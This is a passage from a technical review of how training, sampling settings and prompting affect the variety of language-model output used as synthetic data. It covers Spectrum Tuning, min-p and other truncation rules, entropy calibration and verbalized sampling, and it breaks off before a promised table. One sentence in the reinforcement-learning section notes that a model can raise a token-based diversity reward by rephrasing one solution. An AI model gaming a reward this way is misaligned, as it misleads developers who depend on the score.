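All four models moved closer to the human level, some from above and others from below. But both Gemma models wrote more broken programs afterwards, and the study did not check whether any program solved its problem. Qwen3.5-4B's low starting figure may also reflect the set-up, because the model reasons before answering by default and the researchers allowed only 1,024 tokens.

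The theoretical guarantee behind these results limits the gap in collision probability to the square root of the KL divergence. Collision probability depends on pairs of samples, and the divergence between pairs is twice that between single samples. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any probability to the square root of half the divergence, so the factors of two cancel. The guarantee is weak for long texts. With 200 tokens and an average divergence of 0.005 per token, the limit is 1, the largest gap possible, so the evidence has to come from experiments like the one on CodeNet.

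Collecting varied answers may also not be enough, because adding more solutions to each problem does not help if training still collapses them into one dominant approach (*PRISM*, 2026). Some researchers have therefore changed the SFT loss, for example by adding a term that rewards entropy. Skobelev and colleagues used the ordinary loss, and their results suggest fixing the data first.

### Training on whole sets of outputs

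SFT data usually give one answer to each request. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on many outputs from the same source. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 datasets, including one person's answers to a survey, poems of a certain form and random draws from a numerical distribution.

Each training example begins with a description of the source, followed by several of its outputs in random order. The loss covers only the outputs. When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones to infer what the source is like. A fifth of the examples omit the description, so the model must rely on the outputs alone.

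The ordinary loss already rewards this spread. If four outputs are equally common, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of 1.39, compared with 3.46 for a model that gives 0.97 to one and 0.01 to each of the others. Sorensen and colleagues train for one pass through the data, because a model that sees the same outputs repeatedly can start to memorise them.

They applied the method to base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then compared the results with the ordinary base and tuned versions. The clearest finding was that the ordinary tuned versions were often worse than the base models at continuing a set of examples. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, their accuracy was significantly lower in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7.

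One task was to predict real users' requests to a chatbot after seeing a few earlier ones. The loss was 69.4 for Gemma's base version, 70.2 after Spectrum Tuning and 117 for the ordinary tuned version. The ordinary tuned version gave real requests a much lower probability, a disadvantage for a developer who wants synthetic requests that resemble them. Llama's losses differed much less. They were 72.0 for the base version, 72.0 after Spectrum Tuning and 77.6 for the ordinary tuned version.

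On new multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons. It changed accuracy less, with 3 improvements, 2 declines and 10 ties. On free text it mostly matched the base model, with 28 ties in 33 comparisons. Its main advantages over a base model are therefore more accurate probabilities and a greater share of usable outputs.

Sorensen and colleagues also counted distinct valid outputs among 100 samples on 22 tasks, a measure close to effective semantic diversity. They report that their models often covered more of the possible outputs than either the base or the ordinary tuned versions. But any two different strings count as distinct, so a rewording counts as much as a new idea.

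The drawback of Spectrum Tuning is that it does not produce a chat assistant. Its training data contain no ordinary conversations, and users have to prompt the model with a description of a source of texts instead of a request. Gemma's ordinary tuned version was right 44.6% of the time when predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, compared with 38.6% after Spectrum Tuning. A developer would probably use a Spectrum-tuned model alongside an ordinary tuned one.

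### Keeping the base model's choice of subjects

Collecting varied answers for every kind of request is expensive. Springer and colleagues tried to keep a model's variety even when the fine-tuning data are narrow. Their method aims to preserve the pretrained model's choice of subjects, so that SFT changes only how the model writes about them.

To make this possible, they label the pretraining data. Another model reads each passage and writes a few tags for its topic, setting, characters and so on, which go in front of the passage. The new model learns to write tags first and then text that fits them. During SFT, the tags come between the request and the answer, but the loss excludes them, so training has almost no direct effect on the model's choice of subject. If asked for a story, the finished model might first write tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, and then write the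 story. The developer discards the tags.

Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes in this way and compared them with ordinary models trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows how varied the models' stories were, measured by the entropy of labels for features such as location and genre.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
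| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The paper emphasises the 85% result for its largest model, but the smaller models did less well, and three sizes are too few to tell whether the method improves with scale. The tags matter, because the advantage disappeared when the same models wrote stories without them. Adding tags only during SFT did not work well, so the method is of little use to anyone who starts from a base model trained without tags.

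In the surveys, more fine-tuning data made repetitive models more varied, whereas Springer and colleagues had found that it made them less varied. A further experiment explains this apparent conflict. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of the model's topics followed that of the dataset. More data brings a model's output closer to the dataset, which increases variety if the dataset is varied and reduces it if not. With tags, the model's variety depended much less on the dataset.

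The tags seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. Across nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest model averaged 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without. With tags, it scored lower on seven of the nine tests, usually by about one point, but the averages are close because it scored 8 points higher on a single test of yes-or-no questions. It also scored one point higher on GSM8K. A judge model rated the stories it wrote with tags as more varied at the same level of quality.

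Labelling took about three days on a machine with eight H100 processors, while pretraining the largest model took two. Labelling time does not grow with the size of the model, so it would matter less for a large one. Springer and colleagues also stopped after SFT, so their study does not show whether the variety would survive DPO, which took another 23 points from Olmo 3's chat line.

### Preference tuning that keeps several answers

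The simplest way to protect variety during preference tuning is to choose the training pairs differently. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes DivPO, a method that selects good but rare answers. Training then makes such answers more likely and counters raters' preference for typical text. Checking quality is essential, since many answers are rare because they are wrong.

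Other methods change how training treats two good answers. Ordinary DPO needs one answer marked as better and the other as worse, even if the two are equally good. According to *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026), some variants now allow ties. The paper's own method is for agents that act in several steps and aims to keep more than one successful course of action.

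In reinforcement learning, researchers can add a reward for variety. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) lists versions based on an answer's likelihood, its distance from other answers in an embedding space, or how few tokens it shares with them. But a model can earn the token-based reward by rephrasing the same solution, so the score may rise while the student's training data still contains only one method.

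Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, let the developer specify how common each kind of answer should be. They first trained models to prefer one side of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, for example one more individualist and one more collectivist. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominant, including on topics absent from the training data.

With more training, the models also became worse at giving the other answer when the prompt explicitly asked for it. In most of these cases they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. This matters for synthetic data because developers often ask a tuned model to write as different kinds of people. Extra training on recognising the two views restored much of the models' lost ability and mostly left their default preference unchanged.

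To prevent the default itself from narrowing, Dierking and colleagues add a condition to the usual objective. The model should earn as much reward as possible while the shares of the different views stay close to a target. If the shares had to match exactly, the best solution would be

π(y) = t(z) × π*(y) / π*(z)

where π* is the result of ordinary preference tuning, z is the view that answer y expresses, π*(z) is the total probability of that view, and t(z) is its target share. Suppose ordinary tuning gives one view 95% of the answers and the other 5%, and the target is an even split. Every answer expressing the second view then becomes ten times as likely, and every answer expressing the first about half as likely. Within each view, the better answers keep their advantage.

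A judge model labels the view in each sampled answer, and reinforcement learning moves the share of each view towards its target. In the experiments, this raised the reward on one dimension and brought the balance of views on another closer to its target. If ordinary tuning would have produced a different balance, meeting the target always loses some reward, because it rules out the highest-scoring solution. The developer also has to decide in advance which differences matter, since a model trained to balance individualist and collectivist answers could still give every story the same setting.

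## What temperature and other sampling settings can change

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change how the software draws tokens from it, usually by adjusting the temperature. For each token i in its vocabulary, a model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), summed over all tokens j

Dividing the model's token scores by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each token's original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. At very high temperatures, all tokens become almost equally likely, including those that make no sense in context.

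### Good and bad tokens at one step

Suppose a text has four good next tokens, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02, and a hundred bad ones that share the remaining 0.02. The table shows how temperature changes this step, and how often a text with 10 or 100 such steps would contain no bad token.

| Temperature | All bad tokens | Rarest good token | Effective choices among good tokens | No bad token in 10 steps | No bad token in 100 steps |
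|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.07% | 0.5% | 1.4 | 99% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 2.0% | 1.8 | 82% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 4.3% | 2.4 | 11% | almost 0 |
| 2.0 | 46% | 4.6% | 2.8 | 0.2% | almost 0 |

Each bad token is still rare at a temperature of 2, but there are a hundred of them. The rarest good token gains far less, and above a temperature of about 1.8 its probability falls, reaching 3.4% at 3. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of precision (how much of the output is plausible) and recall (how much of the real range of texts the output covers). Lowering the temperature can improve precision. People usually raise it to get more variety, but this often reduces recall.

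A high temperature does less harm in real texts than in this example, because many steps have one obvious continuation and a model can sometimes recover from an odd word. It can also be useful if a program can reliably discard the failures. With ten independent steps like this one, the good texts would be about as varied as 350 equally likely texts at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would increase that to about 6,400, but each good text would take nearly eight times as many drafts.

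### Rules that cut off the tail

Truncation rules remove unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's:

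keep token i if pᵢ ≥ m × max pⱼ

With m = 0.1, the threshold is 7% if the most likely token has a probability of 70%. If that token has a probability of only 10%, the threshold falls to 1%, so more alternatives remain when no single token is very likely.

Here is what each rule would keep in the example above.

| Rule | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 4 good, 46 bad | 4 good, 46 bad |
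| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 good | 4 good, 79 bad |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 2 good | 4 good |

In this example, min-p keeps all the good tokens and removes all the bad ones at a temperature of 2, because all the good tokens and none of the bad ones are more than a tenth as likely as the most likely token. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from a real model, which has to complete a sentence saying that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The probability of "light" falls from 98.3% to 34.4% when the temperature is raised to 3. Top-p raises it only to 38.2%, while min-p raises it to 80.9% and leaves "sunlight" as the only alternative.

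These figures assume that the software applies the temperature before truncating. If it truncates first, top-p and min-p both keep only the two most likely good tokens in the invented example, and no temperature setting can restore the others. The same settings can therefore give different results in different software.

### Whether good tokens rank above bad ones

Every truncation rule relies on good tokens ranking above bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested this assumption. They define validity as the total probability that a model gives to the set V of all valid outputs:

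Val(p) = Σ p(y), summed over all y in V

Diversity is the effective number of valid outputs, as a share of all the valid outputs that exist:

Div(p) = exp(H) / |V|

H is the entropy of the model's distribution over valid outputs alone, and |V| is the number of valid outputs. Validity and diversity both range from 0 to 1. If we treat the four good tokens above as complete outputs, validity is 0.98 and diversity is 0.56 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, validity falls to 0.54 and diversity rises to 0.82.

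A model has poor order calibration if it ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones, and poor shape calibration if it spreads probability unevenly over the valid continuations. The invented example has perfect order calibration but poor shape calibration. Ideally, each token's probability would be proportional to the number of valid texts that begin with it. This ideal treats all valid texts as equally desirable, which suits random numbers but not a dataset meant to match real texts, where some things should be more common than others.

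To test whether a model ranks valid tokens above invalid ones in open-ended writing, Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced it to continue an unfinished answer with a particular token, let it complete the text greedily, and had a judge model score the result. A token counted as valid if the text scored at least 9 out of 10 for grammar, sense and overall quality. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B began a story with "In". The 507th most likely next token made this "Inebriated" and led to a story that scored 10. The 508th was a Chinese word, and its story scored 5. The 35,007th was "Darth", which led to a story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle that also scored 10. Top-k sampling would have to keep more than 35,000 tokens, many of them bad, to make that story possible.

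Over three consecutive steps, valid and invalid tokens became more mixed, even with the best possible cutoff at each step. But the judge agreed with human labels on only 81% of 100 texts. That many wrong labels would make even a perfectly ordered list look mixed, so some of the apparent mixing may come from the judge's errors.

The researchers then built an oracle filter that for the first two steps allowed only tokens labelled valid, then let the rest of the text be sampled normally. They compared it with each ordinary method at the most varied setting that kept validity at 0.8 or higher.

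| Method | Mean cosine distance | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.69 ± 0.21 |
| Top-k | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Min-p | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.16 |
| Top-p | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.13 |
| Temperature only | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |

Changing only two tokens had a noticeable effect, though the scores vary widely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute the oracle's advantage to better order, but their appendix describes drawing uniformly from 1,000 valid tokens, which would also correct the shape. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from order alone.

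Tasks with a known list of valid answers avoid the judge's errors. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to name a random US state and tested a different oracle, which was given the number of valid tokens at each step but not which ones they were. It kept that many of the top-ranked tokens and achieved perfect validity and diversity, so the model had ranked valid tokens above invalid ones. Top-k, top-p and min-p did worse because no fixed number, share or ratio marked where the valid tokens ended. When models had to write random digits whose sum met a condition, even this oracle fell short because some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones.

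Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran the digit, state and story tests on tuned models. They also measured order in base and tuned checkpoints of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, and found only a slight improvement with size. A plot in their appendix marks base and tuned checkpoints separately, but they give no numbers for the difference and leave the effect of each tuning stage to future work. The study therefore explains why tuned models are hard to diversify by sampling, but doesn't show whether base models are easier.

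### How small losses add up over a text

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also proved that a poor shape becomes more costly as a text gets longer, even when order is perfect. They assume that each token is a fixed fraction q as likely as the one ranked just above it. If v tokens are valid at a step, the chance of an invalid one is about qᵛ. Keeping that chance low requires a small q, but a small q also concentrates probability on the first valid token. If a share 1 − ε of complete texts must be valid, then

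Div ≤ exp(−m × c(ε))

where m is the number of steps with at least two valid tokens. The constant c(ε) is always positive and approaches ln 2 as the permitted error ε approaches zero.

Suppose a text has ten steps with two valid tokens each, and 95% of texts must be valid. Each step can give invalid tokens a total probability of at most about 0.5%, so q is about 0.07 and the model chooses between the two valid tokens in a ratio of roughly 93 to 7. There are 1,024 valid texts, but the model's output is only about as varied as if it chose among 12 equally likely texts. With twenty steps and the same 95% requirement, there are more than a million valid texts, but the output is only about as varied as if there were 48 equally likely ones.

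The share of possible texts that the model covers falls exponentially with length, but the number of different texts can still rise, as it does here from 12 to 48. Someone who needs a thousand stories may care more about the number than the share. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the probability distribution. A model that gave each of ten digits a 10% probability would lose no diversity, however long the text. According to the paper, real models have a steep head and a long tail even on tasks that call for an even spread.

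A second theorem covers the case where the model ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, any cutoff either lets in at least 5% invalid tokens or removes at least 20% of the valid continuations. If 80% of the texts must be valid, only about four steps can use the looser cutoff. The other steps each remove a fifth of the valid continuations, leaving about 3% of the valid texts reachable. No truncation rule can avoid this loss, because it can use only the ranking, but a program that checks validity directly could.

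### Why long samples from base models drift

Base models have the opposite problem in long texts, where their output becomes more random as it goes on. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the entropy per token of a model's own text with the model's log loss on human text. The entropy measures how uncertain the model is while writing. The log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token a person wrote. The two should be equal if the model writes with the right amount of randomness.

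In one experiment, base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end, but the entropy of the models' own text rose.

The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. The model always continues human text in training but continues its own text in generation, so one odd token makes the context slightly unfamiliar and another odd token more likely. When Qwen2.5-14B continued Wikipedia articles, its lowest-entropy samples were repetitive or copied, such as a long list of tropical storms, and its highest-entropy samples were gibberish.

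Larger models do little to fix this for prose. In a simplified model by Cao and colleagues, a text goes off course when it includes something that occurred only once in training. Human language has so many rare words and topics that more data keeps adding new ones, while code has fewer. In the newer model families, the error scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. If those trends continued, reducing the error tenfold would require a model about 700 times larger for code and about 50 million times larger for prose.

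Cao and colleagues plotted base models at temperatures from 0.8 to 1 together with instruction-tuned versions at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduced entropy and raised log loss. Higher log loss means the model gives less probability to what people write, so the researchers treat it as a loss of diversity. Both methods make long texts more stable but less varied. The largest tuned models had too little entropy.

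Llama 3 was an exception, since tuning seemed to increase its calibration error, though Cao and colleagues suspect the tokenizer settings were at fault. Log loss on Wikipedia articles and stories also rises when a model learns a different style, so lost variety does not explain all of the increase after tuning.

In principle, a sampler could calibrate entropy without raising log loss. Ordinary temperature changes each token's probability without considering what comes next. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same text, while token B has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely texts. At a temperature of 0.5, ordinary sampling picks A 31% of the time. Applying the same temperature to whole texts would raise that to 82%, because each of B's texts is unlikely. Whole-text temperature helps to stop drift, since a token that sends the text off course usually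 has many possible continuations.

Computing the probability of every possible text is impossible in practice. Cao and colleagues prove that predicting the entropy of the rest of the text would be enough, but their procedure needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token, and they call it impractical.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues argue that min-p gives better and more varied text than other sampling rules, especially at high temperatures. They report Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

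| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |

Min-p clearly holds up better as the temperature rises. But greedy decoding scored 39.4%, so min-p's biggest leads come at settings nobody would choose for accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 26.3% at a temperature of 2, compared with 6.5% for top-p. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

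Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence on min-p and ran their own maths test on base and tuned versions of nine models, using 31 temperatures and several settings for each sampling rule. They compared the rules' best scores, allowing each rule the same number of settings. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the other rules. With a corrected prompt format, it beat the others for 2 of 12 models.

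Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised the human ratings in the min-p paper, whose first version left out a third of the scores, those for sampling without truncation. They ran 12 separate comparisons of min-p with the other methods, and only one was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new study. In their first study, the software had truncated before applying the temperature, which hid most of the difference between the rules. The new study applied the temperature first and used looser settings. At a temperature of 2, min-p's quality rating was 6.0 out of 10 and top-p's was 1.4. At a temperature of 1, the ratings were nearly equal, at 7.3 and 7.2.

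Part of the remaining disagreement is over min-p's diversity rating at that temperature of 2. The new study reports 7.8, the highest of any setting. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.8 from the published data, which would put it below most of the ratings at a temperature of 1. Neither figure is much use for judging synthetic data, because raters read only one story per setting and so couldn't compare a model's stories with each other.

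Model judges provide little further support for min-p. Its highest win rate against ordinary sampling in creative writing was 56.5%, but the same setting had a win rate of 52.9% with a different random seed.

The critics' maths test also has a gap, because it measures only the highest accuracy, while min-p is meant to allow more variety at an acceptable accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested this trade-off on GSM8K, using 20 settings each for min-p and top-p and measuring variety only among correct answers. Min-p gave better combinations of accuracy and variety, but they tested only one model on one task. They also cite a project that used min-p at a temperature of 1.5 to generate training data for AI agents and found the data more varied and more accurate than data generated with other methods. In the comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, min-p was slightly more varied than top-p but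 less varied than top-k.

Min-p is therefore a sensible safeguard for someone who wants to sample at a high temperature, but the evidence does not show that it beats other sampling rules when each is well tuned.

### Comparing base and tuned models fairly

Many studies compare base and tuned models at one temperature, but the same temperature does not give them the same randomness. Suppose tuning did nothing except square each token's probability and rescale. The tuned model at a temperature of 2 would then be identical to the base model at 1. A study that ran both at 1 would find the tuned model cleaner and less varied, and might conclude that tuning had permanently removed some of the variety.

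Real tuning also changes which tokens rank highest, and temperature can't undo that because it never changes their order. But tuned models are often sharper. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) raised the temperature of tuned models from 0.1 to 1 and found more varied answers with no loss of factual accuracy. The paper suggests that tuning makes models overconfident, which weakens the effect of temperature. Cao and colleagues similarly found that, at a temperature of 1, long texts from base models were too random, while those from the largest tuned models were not random enough. Comparing the two kinds of model at 1 may therefore put both at a disadvantage, since base models may need a lower temperature and tuned models a higher one.

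A fairer method is to run each model at many temperatures, plot diversity against quality, and compare the two curves. If the curves coincide, tuning has only changed the useful range of temperatures. If one is higher everywhere, that model is better for any purpose the two measures capture. If they cross, the choice depends on how much quality the developer needs. The comparison of Llama 3 8B in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* used only default settings, which gives one point on each curve and isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

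Sumita and colleagues compared whole curves for Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, as a baseline for models that merge base and instruction-tuned versions. They summarised each curve by its hypervolume, the area of all combinations of diversity and quality that at least one setting matches or beats. Suppose one model has two settings, one scoring 0.2 for diversity and 0.9 for quality, and the other scoring 0.5 and 0.6. Measured from zero, together they cover an area of 0.36. A model with a single setting at 0.4 and 0.7 covers 0.28.

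This number is convenient but can be misleading. Testing more settings can increase the area but never reduce it, so a fair comparison requires an equally thorough search for each model. A model can also gain area from very varied texts that are too poor to use. When a dataset has a minimum quality standard, a more useful comparison is the greatest diversity each model reaches while meeting that standard, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues did for truncation rules.

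Each model still needs a suitable prompt format, because trying more temperatures can't make up for a missing chat template.

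## Prompting and source material for varied output from tuned models

Sampling settings change how software draws from a model's next-token probabilities, while a new prompt changes the probabilities themselves. A developer can therefore give a tuned model a different prompt for every draft and let the prompts supply the variety. If X is the prompt and Y is the text, the entropy of the whole dataset is

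H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y)

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) measures the variety among texts Y generated from the same prompt X. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much a text reveals about the prompt that produced it. Suppose a model has two effective choices of text for each of 1,000 equally common prompts. The dataset has 2,000 effective choices if no two prompts ever lead to the same text, but only two if the model ignores the differences between the prompts.

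The table shows how a developer might use each of the main methods to get maths problems for ten-year-olds.

| Method | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a bus driver. Write a maths problem for a ten-year-old." |
| List | "Write 20 different maths problems for ten-year-olds." |
| Sequential | The problems so far, then "Write another one that is unlike these." |
| Rotating examples | Three problems drawn at random from a pool, then "Write a fourth." |
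| Verbalized sampling | "Write five maths problems, each with its probability." |
| Empty template (Magpie) | A description of a maths tutor for children, then only the marker that opens the user's turn |
| Grounding | A news report about a flood, then "Write a maths problem using figures from this report." |

### Personas

Tencent AI Lab's PersonaHub is a collection of a billion personas derived from web data. *Polypersona* (2025) lists maths, reasoning, instructions and game characters among PersonaHub's uses. A developer can avoid repeating prompts by adding a different persona to each one, but this makes the output more varied only if the model's answers change with the persona.

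In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested persona prompting with 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas. They used a detailed version of each persona, such as a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers, and a short one, such as "a PR manager". One of their measures was the compression ratio, or how many times smaller a compression program can make the texts. Repetitive texts compress well, so a lower ratio means more varied wording.

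| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, with a length limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Detailed persona, with a length limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |

Human answers to the same prompts scored 2.51. The extra detail in the personas made almost no difference. For Llama, limiting the length helped more than adding a persona, although short texts also contain less repetition for a compression program to remove. Llama repeated long phrases across its answers more often with personas than without.

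This test may understate the value of personas, because every set contained answers to 100 different prompts. A developer who needs 100 answers to one prompt has more to gain. However, Kambhatla and colleagues also found that answers became more alike in meaning across the short and detailed personas as the writing prompt got longer. They conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. Zhu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's persona-based maths problems differed mainly in incidental details.

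Developers also use personas to generate the requests themselves, by asking a model what a given person might want from a chatbot. Kambhatla and colleagues found that two such datasets were less varied than two human-written ones on all five of their measures. They did not test model-written requests made without personas, so personas may still have increased variety.

### Asking for several items at once

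When a model writes 20 problems in one reply, it can avoid repeating itself because the earlier problems are in its context. Separate replies don't share a context, so each may begin with the same high-probability problem.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared three ways of collecting 50 answers to open questions from 18 tuned models. They asked for one answer at a time, two at a time, or every answer the model could give. Their main measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the different answers and divides by the highest possible total for 50 answers. As with effective semantic diversity, repeats add nothing to the score and bad answers add little. The table shows the results for a model picked at random for each question.

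| Request | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality (1–10) | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for all the answers in one list doubled the number of different answers, but the answers were worse and, on another set of questions, less than half as long. Quality also fell from the beginning of a list to the end. A developer can limit these problems by asking for short lists, or by asking for a long list of topics and then requesting a full text on each.

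Coverage also depends on the choice of model. Always using the best single model gave a coverage of 23.8%, while picking the best model for each question would have given 33.0%. A trained selector that picked a model before seeing any answers reached 26.3%.

### Showing earlier items and rotating examples

A sequential prompt shows the model what it has already written, so it can keep track of earlier items across many replies as it would within a single list. The total input grows quickly. If each item is 100 tokens long and the prompt always includes all earlier items, the model must read about 50 million tokens to write 1,000 items, which total only 100,000 tokens. A developer can instead show a sample of the earlier items, or just their topics.

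Telling a model what to avoid also works less well than expected. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told models to avoid clichéd names in stories, name collisions did not fall. Banning each model's 20 favourite names reduced collisions from 7.3% to about 1.6%, but most of those that remained involved new favourites, such as "Hemlock" for Gemma. Models also invented more names, and the share of English characters whose first name appears in official records fell from 52% to 20%.

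A running count of the names already used avoids this problem, because it also detects names that the model newly starts to overuse. In the method that cut collisions to 0.4%, the model proposed five sets of names for each story, and a program used the count to choose one. Proposing several sets and picking one without the count reduced collisions by 89% on average, compared with 95% for the full method, so most of the gain came from asking for several options and choosing names separately from the writing.

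Rotating examples, as *Self-Instruct* did, changes the prompt without listing anything to avoid. A pool of 20 examples gives 1,140 sets of three, though many overlap and all draw on the same 20 examples. A developer can add the model's own output to the pool, but if that output is repetitive, later prompts will be too. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *Magpie* that synthetic datasets tend to become less diverse as they grow, and that methods of this kind depend heavily on the choice of starting examples.

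A developer can also vary the language in which a model reasons before it answers. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) found that pooling answers from several reasoning languages increased variety further and covered more cultural knowledge and values.

### Letting the model write the user's turn

Magpie uses the chat template to get a tuned model to write user requests. Xu, Jiang and colleagues send the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues with something a user might plausibly write, such as a question about what material to use for building a nest. They then send this request back to the model as a normal prompt and record the answer.

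The method works even for models whose fine-tuning loss excluded the users' messages. Xu, Jiang and colleagues suspect that these models still retain some memory of how requests are distributed. The prompt can be identical every time, in which case all the variety comes from the model. The developer can also add a description of the chatbot to steer the requests towards maths, code or another language.

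Magpie produced 4 million requests with answers using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. On a two-dimensional map of embeddings, the larger model's requests covered the areas of three earlier synthetic datasets, including Alpaca, and extended beyond them. The map does not show how evenly the requests cover different topics, and more than half of the requests simply asked for information. Magpie may also miss much of what real users ask. Sorensen and colleagues found that ordinary tuned models gave real users' requests a lower probability than their base versions did, although they did not test Magpie's set-up.

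Magpie can supply many different requests, but the tuned model still answers each in its usual way.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to get around the effects of typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar text. Their standard prompt asks for five responses, each with a text and a numerical probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. The user's request, such as one for a short story about a bear, follows unchanged. To get less typical answers, the developer can ask only for responses with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10. Lower thresholds gave more varied texts.

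Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, but that what is typical depends on the prompt. When asked for one joke, the model gives the best-known joke. When asked for five, it gives an ordinary list of jokes, and when asked for jokes with probabilities, it gives a list that reflects how common different jokes were in pretraining. As evidence, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, its probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining dataset, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

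The developer does not have to use the stated probabilities. In the writing experiments, all five texts counted as output, so the probabilities affected the results only by influencing what the model wrote.

When asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," one model repeatedly wrote about a woman called Elara who had left her partner. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much semantic diversity as asking for one text at a time. Quality fell somewhat in smaller models but less in larger ones, which also gained more variety.

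Verbalized sampling also recovered some of the variety lost in tuning. On poems, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 45.4% for diversity. After SFT and DPO, its Tulu version scored 10.8% when asked for one poem at a time and about 30% with verbalized sampling. These scores don't measure quality, so bad poems from the base model may account for some of the remaining gap.

### Whether the probabilities matter

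Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several texts and their probabilities. Human ratings help separate the effects of these two requests. Raters scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

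For jokes, the list accounts for nearly all of the gain. For poems and stories, the probabilities add more than the list does.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested the method on synthetic data. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition maths questions with each kind of prompt, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. They then fine-tuned three small models on each set. The table shows the fine-tuned models' average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

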